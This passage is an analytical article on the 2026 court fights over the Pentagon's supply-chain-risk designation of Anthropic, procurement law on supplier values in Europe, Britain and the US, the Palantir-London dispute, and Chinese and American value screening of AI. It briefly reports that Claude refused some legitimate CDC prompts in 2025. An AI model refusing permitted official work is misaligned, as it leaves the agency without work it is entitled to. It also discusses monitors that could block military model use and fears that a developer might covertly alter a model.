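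The department's reasons came largely from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. He cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its power to change the model, and he warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. He also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

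The government's lawyers later also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This is the clearest example in either case of Anthropic's caution interfering with official work. But the agency was using the commercial model, not the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

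### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards the company reportedly negotiated alongside the "all lawful purposes" wording restrict any uses the law allows. If they do, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something it had refused Anthropic. If they only restate existing law, OpenAI conceded the point in dispute.

Amodei took the second view. In an internal memo, which The Information published in early March, he dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He wrote the memo on the day Anthropic lost a customer to OpenAI, so his account deserves some skepticism. If OpenAI runs the safety layer and can use it to block requests, it may have more technical power over military use than Anthropic ever had. The version of Claude that Anthropic supplied to the government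 had only a limited monitor, which could not intervene in what the model did and whose scores Anthropic could not see.

Not all OpenAI staff welcomed the outcome. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything in August. She decided the case by summary judgment, which a judge may grant when the important facts are not in dispute.

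Lin first considered whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something likely to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in that action. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. The government's lawyers argued that a contract negotiation involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had argued in public about how far the state should use a powerful new technology.

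She relied on the government's own words as evidence of its motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic had kept its two limits for two years, but nobody in the department raised the idea of a supply-chain risk until the negotiations had reached the newspapers. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, when he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

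The government answered that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin thought its other arguments undercut this claim. The government's lawyers had told her they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract allowed. If so, she reasoned, accepting the department's terms on 27 February would not have spared the company the punishment, so the refusal alone could not explain it.

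Her second ground was due process. The Constitution's Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government brands it a danger and takes away its right to compete for contracts. Anthropic knew that the department disliked its terms, but it did not learn the factual basis for the security finding until it sued. Lin thought earlier notice could well have changed the result, because Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, was mistaken. Anthropic cannot access, alter or turn off a model once it has delivered it to the department. The government did not answer the company's evidence on this, and it stopped arguing that such interference was possible.

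Section 3252 is aimed at adversaries who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a military system. Lin read those words as covering covert acts and hacking, not openly stated contract terms. She also found that the department had broken its own procedures. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he offered only a standard sentence saying that none were available. Department regulations required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it.

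By then the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. As Lin put it, "That leaves only one factor unique to Anthropic on which Defendants rely: 'trust.'" Officials distrusted Anthropic mainly because of its public criticism and its questions about how the military used Claude. If that were enough to justify the label, she reasoned, the secretary could apply it to any supplier he found arrogant or difficult.

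Lin's reasoning does not give Anthropic a right to military contracts. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her remedy leaves it free to end its contracts lawfully. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

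### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled against it

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, but that statute was not before the court.

The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas held that this definition requires no bad motive. He was willing to assume that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a developer that restricts its product out of conscience can still be a supply-chain risk.

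Anthropic pointed out that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He was right that a military can't run the same model for years while its rivals upgrade. But Lin had considered future models too, and noted that the department and its cloud providers test every new version and decide when to install it.

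Testing is only a partial answer, since nobody can test a model in every situation that might arise in a war. But that limit applies to every supplier's models, which is why the government's concession in California matters so much. Anthropic differed from the other suppliers because it had announced which uses it objected to. That announcement is relevant evidence, since a company with known objections is probably more likely to train those objections into its models. But it falls far short of showing that the company would do so secretly after promising not to.

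The majority also accepted that the department had no suitable milder option. The military uses Claude through contractors as well as directly, and Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of it.

Katsas held that any mistake over notice had done no harm. The department sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, the company responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. Since Anthropic had made its case and lost, it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority also held that the need for speed justified acting before hearing from Anthropic. This is the least convincing part of the ruling. Hegseth had announced in February that "This decision is final", which makes the later review look like a formality. The department also gave itself up to 180 days to remove the product, which weakens the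 claim that it was too dangerous to discuss first. However, the country was at war at the time, and the same panel had cited the "active military conflict" in April when it refused to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) presents the majority's free-speech reasoning at length. Katsas agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion from the supply chain was a serious penalty, but he disagreed about the cause. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating.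 It acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults and concluded, "The nub of this dispute was contractual."

### Refusal or criticism?

Both courts looked for what had changed in February. Katsas concluded that Anthropic's refusal must have been the cause, because the company had criticised military uses of AI for years without being penalised. Lin concluded that it must have been the publicity, since Anthropic had also kept its limits for years without penalty. Timing can't settle which was the cause, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and a public criticism.

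The best evidence for Katsas's view is that Hegseth made his threat two days before that statement and tied it to the contract term. He would presumably have dropped the threat if Anthropic had signed. The best evidence for Lin's view is Michael's memorandum, in which a senior official listed the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons for a security finding. Lin and Katsas also applied different legal tests, which may have mattered. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted regardless of Anthropic's speech, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

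The department probably acted because of the refusal, but the government went as far as it did because of the publicity. If the department had simply wanted an AI model without limits, it would not have needed to forbid a parts supplier from using Claude for its accounts, or to seek a ban at agencies with no role in defence. Lin was considering those broader measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, for which a contractual explanation is much easier to believe.

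### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have decided the Washington case for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not address the free-speech claim. The 2018 Act uses "manipulate" alongside phrases such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson read it to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

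She also argued that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The danger extends beyond AI, because almost every software supplier decides what its product will and will not do, and changes it in updates. If any such decision can count as manipulation, only the secretary's judgement of what is risky limits the statute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association for the computer and communications industry, raises a similar objection, that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might count against them.

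The majority's reading has some support, because Congress wrote "any person" into the 2018 Act where the earlier statute has "adversary", and a court should assume that Congress meant something by the change. But the change concerns who can pose a risk, not what they must do to pose one, and Henderson's argument seems stronger on that second question. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest a different target.

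### Where the appeals stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

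In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order in April. Both sides asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The two decisions now conflict on the Constitution, though not on the wording of either statute. Such a conflict between appeals courts would make Supreme Court review more likely.

For the moment the results differ from one measure to the next.

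| Measure | Reach | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Every federal agency | Northern District of California barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, 27 February | All military contractors, suppliers and partners, even for civilian work | Struck down; the government conceded that it had no legal basis |
| Designation under section 3252, 3 March | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Struck down |
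| Designation under the 2018 Act, 3 March | The department's supply chain, including its contractors' use of Claude for it | D.C. Circuit upheld it; rehearing petition filed |

### Refusing to buy and punishing

The government's strongest argument is about democracy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict surveillance, but neither can easily change a private company's terms of service. If a developer can decide by contract which lawful operations the military may carry out, it has a share of public power that nobody gave it. The terms are also vague in borderline cases. Reasonable people could disagree over when intelligence collection becomes "mass surveillance", and commanders would not want to argue about it with a supplier during an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, whose brief was the only one filed on the government's side in Washington,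 said in a statement for the institute that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but that people accountable to the public should set the terms of war.

All of this justifies the department in insisting on "any lawful use" and in buying from someone else if it can't get it, but it is a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a security threat. The company had told the department about its limits before the new contract, offered to help with the transition and had no technical way to enforce its terms. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the hearing in May that the government can simply not buy the model if it doesn't meet its needs. A supplier that openly refuses a job gives its customer time to find another one, so it is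 less of a danger than a supplier that accepts the job and keeps its objections to itself. Punishing open refusals will tend to produce more suppliers of the second kind.

The distinction attracted support from people not normally allied with a Silicon Valley company. Retired senior officers, a former defence secretary and 149 former judges backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, Calvert (2026) at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations against businesses and attacking them on social media.

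Contractors are the hard case, because the department could buy nothing from Anthropic and still depend on Claude if a contractor runs it inside a targeting system. The department therefore needs some power over what its contractors use, but it can have that power without finding that the supplier is dangerous. It could require in its contracts that any AI model used for military work come without usage limits. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already appear to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memorandum never mentioned subcontractors as a reason for the designation.

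A useful test is whether the supplier can end the dispute by walking away. A company that loses a contract because of its terms can sell to other customers and bid again with different terms. Anthropic offered to walk away, but the government still tried to cut it off from customers with no connection to the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. Anthropic forecast that it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue if all the measures took effect. The government could have changed suppliers without threatening losses close to that scale.

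### What the rulings mean for values

Neither court would let a government exclude a developer merely for holding or expressing values. Both treated Anthropic's advocacy as protected speech, and the department won in the D.C. Circuit because two judges believed it had acted for a different reason. But a government may respond to actions a developer takes because of its values, including the terms it offers. At a minimum, the department can decline those terms and buy elsewhere. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, the department can also treat the terms as a security risk and remove the product from its contractors' military work.

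Even an ordinary refusal to buy has constitutional limits. Courts have applied the First Amendment when the government cancels contracts or refuses to award them, though they balance the supplier's rights against the government's needs as a customer. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. He would not answer yes or no, but she thought existing law already prohibited such a cancellation.

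The rulings do not decide whether a government may favour a developer for its values, since both statutes deal only with risk. Some of the reasoning still applies to that question, though not as law. If good intentions can't save Anthropic from exclusion, because the test is what the company does, they are also a poor reason to choose it. A buyer who wants a cautious model should look at how the model behaves and what the contract requires. Lin's treatment of "trust" supports the same conclusion. She would not accept officials' dislike of a company's public statements as evidence that its product was dangerous, and their approval of such statements is no better evidence that a product is safe.

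The law still protects a favoured developer's rivals less than it protects a punished developer. Anthropic could point to a public order, a formal finding and many insults. A competitor that lost a contract because officials preferred Anthropic's mission would have to prove that it lost the work because of its own speech, probably without such a record. That case would be much easier to bring if officials said openly that they had chosen a supplier for its opinions. Hegseth came close to saying this when he promised "a better and more patriotic service", since patriotism is also a value that a company can claim.

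## May a public buyer reward or punish a company's values?

In the European Union and Britain, a public buyer generally has to announce in advance what it will score, and it can score only what concerns the purchase. A European minister who promised to switch to a more patriotic supplier, as Hegseth did, would therefore probably have given the losing company a strong case in court. American agencies have more freedom over what they score, but they must first decide whether a company is fit to hold a contract.

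### The subject-matter link in European law

The EU's main procurement law, *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014), covers most public contracts above certain values. Under Article 67, the buyer must choose the "most economically advantageous tender", which need not be the cheapest. The buyer can give marks for quality and for environmental or social benefits, provided each criterion is linked to the subject-matter of the contract.

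Article 67(3) defines that link broadly. A criterion qualifies if it relates to the goods or services in any respect and at any stage of their life cycle. That includes how the supplier makes or trades them, even if the process does not change the finished product. For example, a town hall can prefer coffee from growers who received a fair price.

Under Recital 97, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, the required link to the contract's subject matter excludes criteria about "general corporate policy", because such a policy is not specific to how the supplier makes or provides what is on offer. Buyers therefore may not require bidders to have a particular policy on corporate social or environmental responsibility. Recitals are not themselves binding, but courts use them to interpret the directive's articles.

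The EU's Court of Justice had already made much the same distinction in *Commission v Netherlands* (2012), a case about coffee machines for the province of North Holland. The court accepted that the province could give marks for fair-trade ingredients, but objected to its reliance on particular labels. It also objected to a requirement that bidders meet "criteria of sustainability of purchases and socially responsible business", because bidders could not tell from those words what they had to prove.

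A criterion called "commitment to AI safety" would have the same weakness. Article 67 also forbids criteria that give the buyer unrestricted freedom of choice, and the buyer must be able to verify what bidders tell it. An official would have no way to decide whether a developer's mission statement deserved six marks or nine.

A company's character does matter at an earlier stage, when the buyer decides who may compete. Under Article 57, buyers must exclude companies convicted of offences such as fraud and corruption. They may also exclude a company for grave professional misconduct that makes its integrity questionable, or for serious failures under an earlier public contract. An excluded company can usually get back in by compensating for the harm and changing its practices. But an unusually principled developer gains no advantage at this stage over others allowed to compete.

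### The British rules

Britain kept most of this after leaving the EU. Under section 23 of the *Procurement Act 2023*, a buyer must be satisfied that its award criteria relate to the subject-matter of the contract, are "sufficiently clear, measurable and specific", and are a proportionate way of assessing bids. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance assessing competitive tenders* confirms that social and cultural criteria must meet the same test, so a buyer cannot avoid it by describing a company's values as a social benefit.

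Exclusion also works much as it does in the EU. Schedule 6 of the *Procurement Act 2023* lists the mandatory grounds, which are mostly serious offences. Schedule 7 lists the discretionary ones, including professional misconduct that casts doubt on a supplier's integrity, poor performance of earlier contracts and threats to national security. The buyer must also conclude that the problem is continuing or likely to happen again. A developer could well meet this test if it lied to a public customer about its test results, but not because its chief executive holds unwelcome opinions.

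It is less clear whether a buyer could exclude a developer for breaking its own safety framework. Professional misconduct can include a serious breach of ethical or professional standards, so a buyer might argue that the framework is such a standard. That would be hard to argue, because the developer wrote the framework and can usually rewrite it. The buyer would have a much stronger reason to exclude a developer that misled customers about whether it had followed the framework.

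British courts were wary of moral boycotts long before the 2023 Act. In the 1980s Lewisham council, in south London, decided to avoid Shell's products because of the group's links with apartheid South Africa. The High Court ruled against the council in *R v Lewisham London Borough Council, ex parte Shell UK* (1988). Promoting good race relations was a lawful aim, but the council also wanted to pressure Shell into giving up lawful business abroad, and that purpose made the whole decision unlawful. The Local Government Act 1988 then barred councils from considering contractors' political affiliations or interests when awarding contracts.

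These rules cover only purchasing, so ministers can still sign memoranda with a company or write letters praising it. A free pilot is harder to classify because the government pays nothing, but the company that runs it may have an advantage when bidding for the paid contract.

### Responsible contractors in the United States

American officials judge a supplier's character more directly. Federal agencies may award contracts only to companies that meet Congress's definition of "responsible". A company needs enough money, the capacity to deliver on time, the right skills and equipment, and a satisfactory record of past performance. It also needs "a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics". The contracting officer must find that the company is responsible, and a lack of clear information counts against the company.

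This test concerns a company's record rather than its values. Officers consult a federal database of matters such as criminal convictions, civil findings of fault and contracts that agencies ended because the supplier failed to perform. A mission statement doesn't improve that record, nor should an unpopular opinion count against the company. Responsibility is also normally pass or fail, so an officer who finds two bidders responsible doesn't give extra marks to the one with better ethics.

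An agency can debar a company, which usually keeps it out of all federal contracts for some years. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, officials may debar a company only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment". A company accused of lacking integrity also has procedural rights. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the D.C. Circuit held that the military had violated due process by rejecting a dairy supplier for lack of integrity without first telling it about the allegations.

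American agencies have more discretion when they choose between responsible bidders. They must judge proposals solely on the factors in the solicitation, the document that invites bids, but federal law has no express equivalent of the subject-matter link. An agency that announced it would score "safety culture" would therefore face fewer obstacles than a British ministry. The factor would still have to allow a meaningful comparison of the bids and, as the Pentagon case showed, the agency could not use it to punish a company for its speech.

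### London and Palantir

The British rules came under pressure in 2026, when London's Metropolitan Police tried to hire Palantir, an American data-analysis company that works for the US military and immigration services. Palantir's software would have automated intelligence analysis in criminal investigations, at a cost of £25.3 million in the first year and £24.8 million in an optional second year. The Met had already budgeted for the software. Local Government Lawyer's *Palantir moves to sue Mayor of London over blocked Met AI contract* reports that the force was cutting 1,150 posts and expected the system to do the work of 500 of them.

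The contract needed approval from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the force. On 20 May the deputy mayor for policing, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, refused it.

Her stated reasons concerned how the Met had handled the purchase. It had engaged with only one potential supplier and had not submitted its procurement strategy to her for approval. She concluded that it had not shown the deal to be value for money. City Hall called this a "clear and serious breach" of procurement rules, according to the London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026).

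The Met replied that it had followed the rules. Local Government Lawyer's *London Mayor blocks £50m Metropolitan police deal with US tech company Palantir* reports that the force had used a Crown Commercial Service framework, which lets public bodies buy from suppliers the government has already approved. Other police forces and departments had hired Palantir in the same way. Using a framework may well make a purchase lawful, but it does not prove that the buyer got a good price, so both sides could have been partly right. MOPAC's objection had nothing to do with who Palantir was and would have applied equally to a contract with Anthropic.

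Khan's spokesperson had also spoken of his "concerns about using public money to support firms who act contrary to London's values". Campaigners had been attacking Palantir for its work with the Israeli military and American immigration enforcement, and hundreds of thousands of people had signed a petition against its British contracts. None of this concerned the software the Met wanted. If Khan had worried that Palantir might misuse police data, he could have asked for contract terms to prevent it, but no terms in a London police contract could have resolved an objection to the company's other customers.

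Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, accused the mayor of "putting politics over public safety". The company took MOPAC to the High Court, arguing that the decision had unlawfully taken Palantir's values and ethics into account. MOPAC denied this, and a judge set the trial for January 2027, according to Reuters' *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived ‘values’* (2026).

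Before that hearing, Khan had already approved a £2 million pilot that gave Palantir some of the work for at least 12 months while the Met looked for a longer-term supplier (Sheera, 2026, *Sadiq Khan Backtracks on Blocking Palantir From Met Contract*). The pilot fits MOPAC's account better than the view that Khan had ruled Palantir out on moral grounds, because a small temporary contract followed by a proper competition would address the procedural complaint.

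Evidence of Khan's private reasons might have come out at trial. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Mayor of London will have text messages and emails searched*, the High Court heard at a preliminary hearing that his texts and emails would be searched for evidence. But the parties settled on 14 October. Koopman's *Khan climbdown* (2026) reports that both withdrew their allegations, and that Palantir had sued partly to protect itself from discrimination in future competitions.

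MOPAC said in a joint statement that its decision "was not based on Palantir's values or ethics". It accepted that reports of the spokesperson's remark, which came before the decision, could have given the wrong impression, and said Palantir was free to bid again. Prinsley (2026) reports in *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’* that the case may have cost taxpayers up to £3.3 million. Khan separately praised Palantir's contribution to jobs and investment in London.

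A negotiated statement is weak evidence of what Khan was thinking in May, and the settlement means that no court has decided whether he acted lawfully. MOPAC's defence is more revealing, because it relied on a plausible procedural reason and insisted that values had played no part in the decision, rather than claiming a right to consider them. Khan's praise for Anthropic's values in March carried no legal risk because his letter did not award a contract, whereas a similar remark about Palantir led to five months of legal dispute because a contract was at stake.

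Some politicians still want public buyers to consider ethics. The London Assembly's *After Palantir Assembly calls greater investment British businesses* argues that major contracts involving sensitive data should reflect "high standards of ethics", not just cost. In June a committee of MPs found a "clear mismatch with UK values" in Palantir and urged the government to use a break clause in the company's £330 million NHS contract. The MPs also warned that public services depended too heavily on Palantir. A buyer can act much more safely on concerns about dependence than on concerns about values, for example by requiring that its data can be moved easily to another supplier.

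### California's plan for vendor certifications

On 30 March 2026, weeks after the Pentagon shut out Anthropic, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on how the state buys AI. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies seeking state business. Suppliers would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance.

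The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presents this as a way to ensure that AI companies "meet strong standards". But the order itself calls only for recommendations, which the state "may" use where existing procurement law permits, and it gives nobody enforceable rights. The deadline passed in late July. In September Newsom mentioned the March instructions in the preamble to another AI order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), but California does not appear to have adopted the certifications since.

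If it does adopt them, it will make some stated values riskier to fake. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that a company that misrepresented its safeguards could face claims under existing laws on fraud in government contracting. That is an improvement on a press release, but the company would still be certifying itself, and it could satisfy the fraud laws by truthfully describing a poor safeguard. A European buyer would also have to ask narrower questions, because a company's policies across all its technology come close to the general corporate policies that recital 97 excludes.

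The order is stricter about misconduct. Newsom asked for reforms to stop state bodies from contracting with companies that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. This is a sound way to bring ethics into purchasing, because officials would rely on a court's finding about what a company did.

Newsom also ordered the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal supply-chain-risk designation. If the officer thinks a designation is improper, the state must help its agencies keep buying from the company. Ropes & Gray note that many people saw this provision as a response to the Anthropic dispute. It is unclear whether the provision covers Anthropic, because it applies to "new" designations and the Pentagon made its formal findings on 3 March. It would at least protect a company from being punished twice for the same disagreement, though it does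 not favour that company over its rivals.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The federal government was meanwhile moving in the opposite direction. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a standard AI clause for its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, which other agencies buy from. The draft required suppliers to license their systems to the government for any lawful purpose and barred them from using government data to train models for other customers. It also had a term on political neutrality. Wiley, another law firm, discusses the draft alongside Newsom's order in *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards*.

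GSA adopted a revised clause about six months later. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that it would take effect on 19 October and included some changes industry groups had requested. GSA issued it as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from the standing purchasing rules without first completing a full rulemaking. Some commenters on the draft were relieved, but Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that they still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

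California wants suppliers to explain how they prevent misuse, whereas GSA's draft would have stopped them from using their own policies to block any lawful use. If the licence term survived the revisions, a developer with red lines would have to give them up for federal customers or stay out of the catalogue. The term is still a fairer way to deal with usage limits than the designation of Anthropic, because it applies to every supplier and each can read it in advance.

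### A ministry buys a "safety-first" chatbot

Suppose a labour ministry in Britain or an EU country wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, and the minister asks officials to find a "safety-first" supplier. Officials cannot score that phrase, so they have to find out what the minister is worried about. The chatbot might give a claimant wrong advice, reveal someone's personal data or respond badly to a person in distress. The ministry can test for each of these problems or cover it in the contract.

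| What the minister wants to reward | Can the ministry score it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to 1,000 test questions, including attempts to trick the model | Yes | It measures the product |
| A promise to report serious faults within 24 hours and give notice of model updates | Yes | It concerns the service under this contract |
| Limits on where the supplier stores claimants' data and who can read it | Yes | It concerns security under this contract |
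| Outside tests of the model on offer | Yes, if the ministry accepts equivalent evidence from every bidder | It concerns how the supplier made and checked this product |
| A published safety framework | Not merely for having one | It is a general corporate policy |
| A reputation for caution | No | Officials cannot measure it fairly |
| A mission to benefit humanity | No | It describes the company |
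| The chief executive's essays on AI risk | No | They are not part of the product or the service |

The safety framework is the hardest of these to classify. An AI developer often sells the same model to everyone, so a company-wide policy can directly shape the product, whereas a coffee company's ethics policy may have little to do with a particular bag of beans. The ministry can take account of that effect, for example by asking each bidder which dangerous behaviours it tested this model for, what it found and what it changed as a result. A developer that takes its framework seriously should have good answers, but one without a framework can still compete if it did the same work.

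The wording matters a lot. Suppose bidder A is famous for its caution and bidder B is not. The ministry gives 30 marks to a chatbot that mishandles fewer than 10 of the 1,000 test questions, and 20 marks to one that mishandles between 10 and 25. A's chatbot mishandles 20 and B's mishandles 8, so B wins by 10 marks if their bids are otherwise equal.

Now suppose the ministry had added 15 marks for "commitment to safety", and officials who admire A give it 14 and B 3. A gains 11 marks on B and wins by one. The ministry has bought the less safe chatbot because its maker talks about safety more convincingly. B would have good grounds for a legal challenge, though in Britain it would normally have only 30 days to bring one. That period could begin when B first read the criterion in the tender documents, before anyone had scored a bid.

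The ministry can also require every bidder to accept the reporting and security terms, then use the marks to compare how well the chatbots work. If a bidder has broken similar terms in an earlier public contract, officials can consider whether that record justifies excluding it.

These rules have a drawback. A developer's values might be most useful in a situation that nobody foresaw when the ministry wrote the contract, and the ministry can't give marks for good judgement it has no way to test. It can limit the damage by keeping the contract term short and reserving the right to repeat the tests after every model update and to leave if the chatbot fails.

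## How do governments screen AI for cultural and political values?

Testing whether a chatbot has the right values is much harder than testing it on benefit rules, which have right answers, and governments disagree about which values are right. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic refers to models that "reflect democratic values" but includes no way to check whether they do. China has a written test with pass marks. American agencies collect documents about political neutrality from their suppliers, and some members of Congress would rather exclude models by country of origin.

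### China's question banks

China's rules apply to generative AI services open to the public, whether or not the state buys them. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". In 2012, the Communist Party adopted an official list of twelve such values, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law.

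In China, a company can't lawfully launch an AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people until it completes a filing, which works much like a licence. The company assesses the service's safety and sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, usually through a provincial office. Officials there also test the model, and the national office makes the final decision.

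According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the Measures directly govern these services, and technical documents add more specific requirements. The current technical standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. Some of the firms tested against the standard helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek.

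The drafters turned values such as patriotism and harmony into eight kinds of content that a model must not produce, starting with incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The others include separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods and anything that damages the "national image". Nine more kinds concern discrimination, for example by gender, age, belief or health. The remaining fourteen, which bring the total to 31, cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers in fields like medicine.

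An assessor checks the model's answers with three sets of questions.

| What the assessor tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% do |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

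The third set stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether. The set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 15 out of 300. The first test covers the answers the model gives, so the developer has to teach it an acceptable way to discuss these subjects.

The standard also requires developers to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so developers can't meet it just by filtering that output.

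These numbers make the test look more objective than it is, because somebody has to decide whether a remark about a famine, for example, damages the national image. A company that assesses its own model can write its own questions. The standard also suggests training models against banks of risky questions, so a high score may partly show that the model has learned the test. The pass mark is fairly lenient too, since a model can give 100 forbidden answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that China can enforce the stricter requirements while its companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

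The translators also explain that *anquan*, the Chinese word they usually render as "safety", can mean "security" too. A safe model under this standard protects people's privacy and avoids undermining the state. A developer in Beijing and one in San Francisco could both call themselves safety-first and mean quite different things.

### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers only the large language models that federal agencies buy, so developers can still sell other customers a model that fails the order's requirements.

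Trump set two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find them.

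The passage of the order quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) gives one example of a dogma, "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Russell Vought, the White House budget director, left out the example when he restated the principle for agencies five months later. His version sounds more even-handed, but suppliers still know which political judgements prompted the order.

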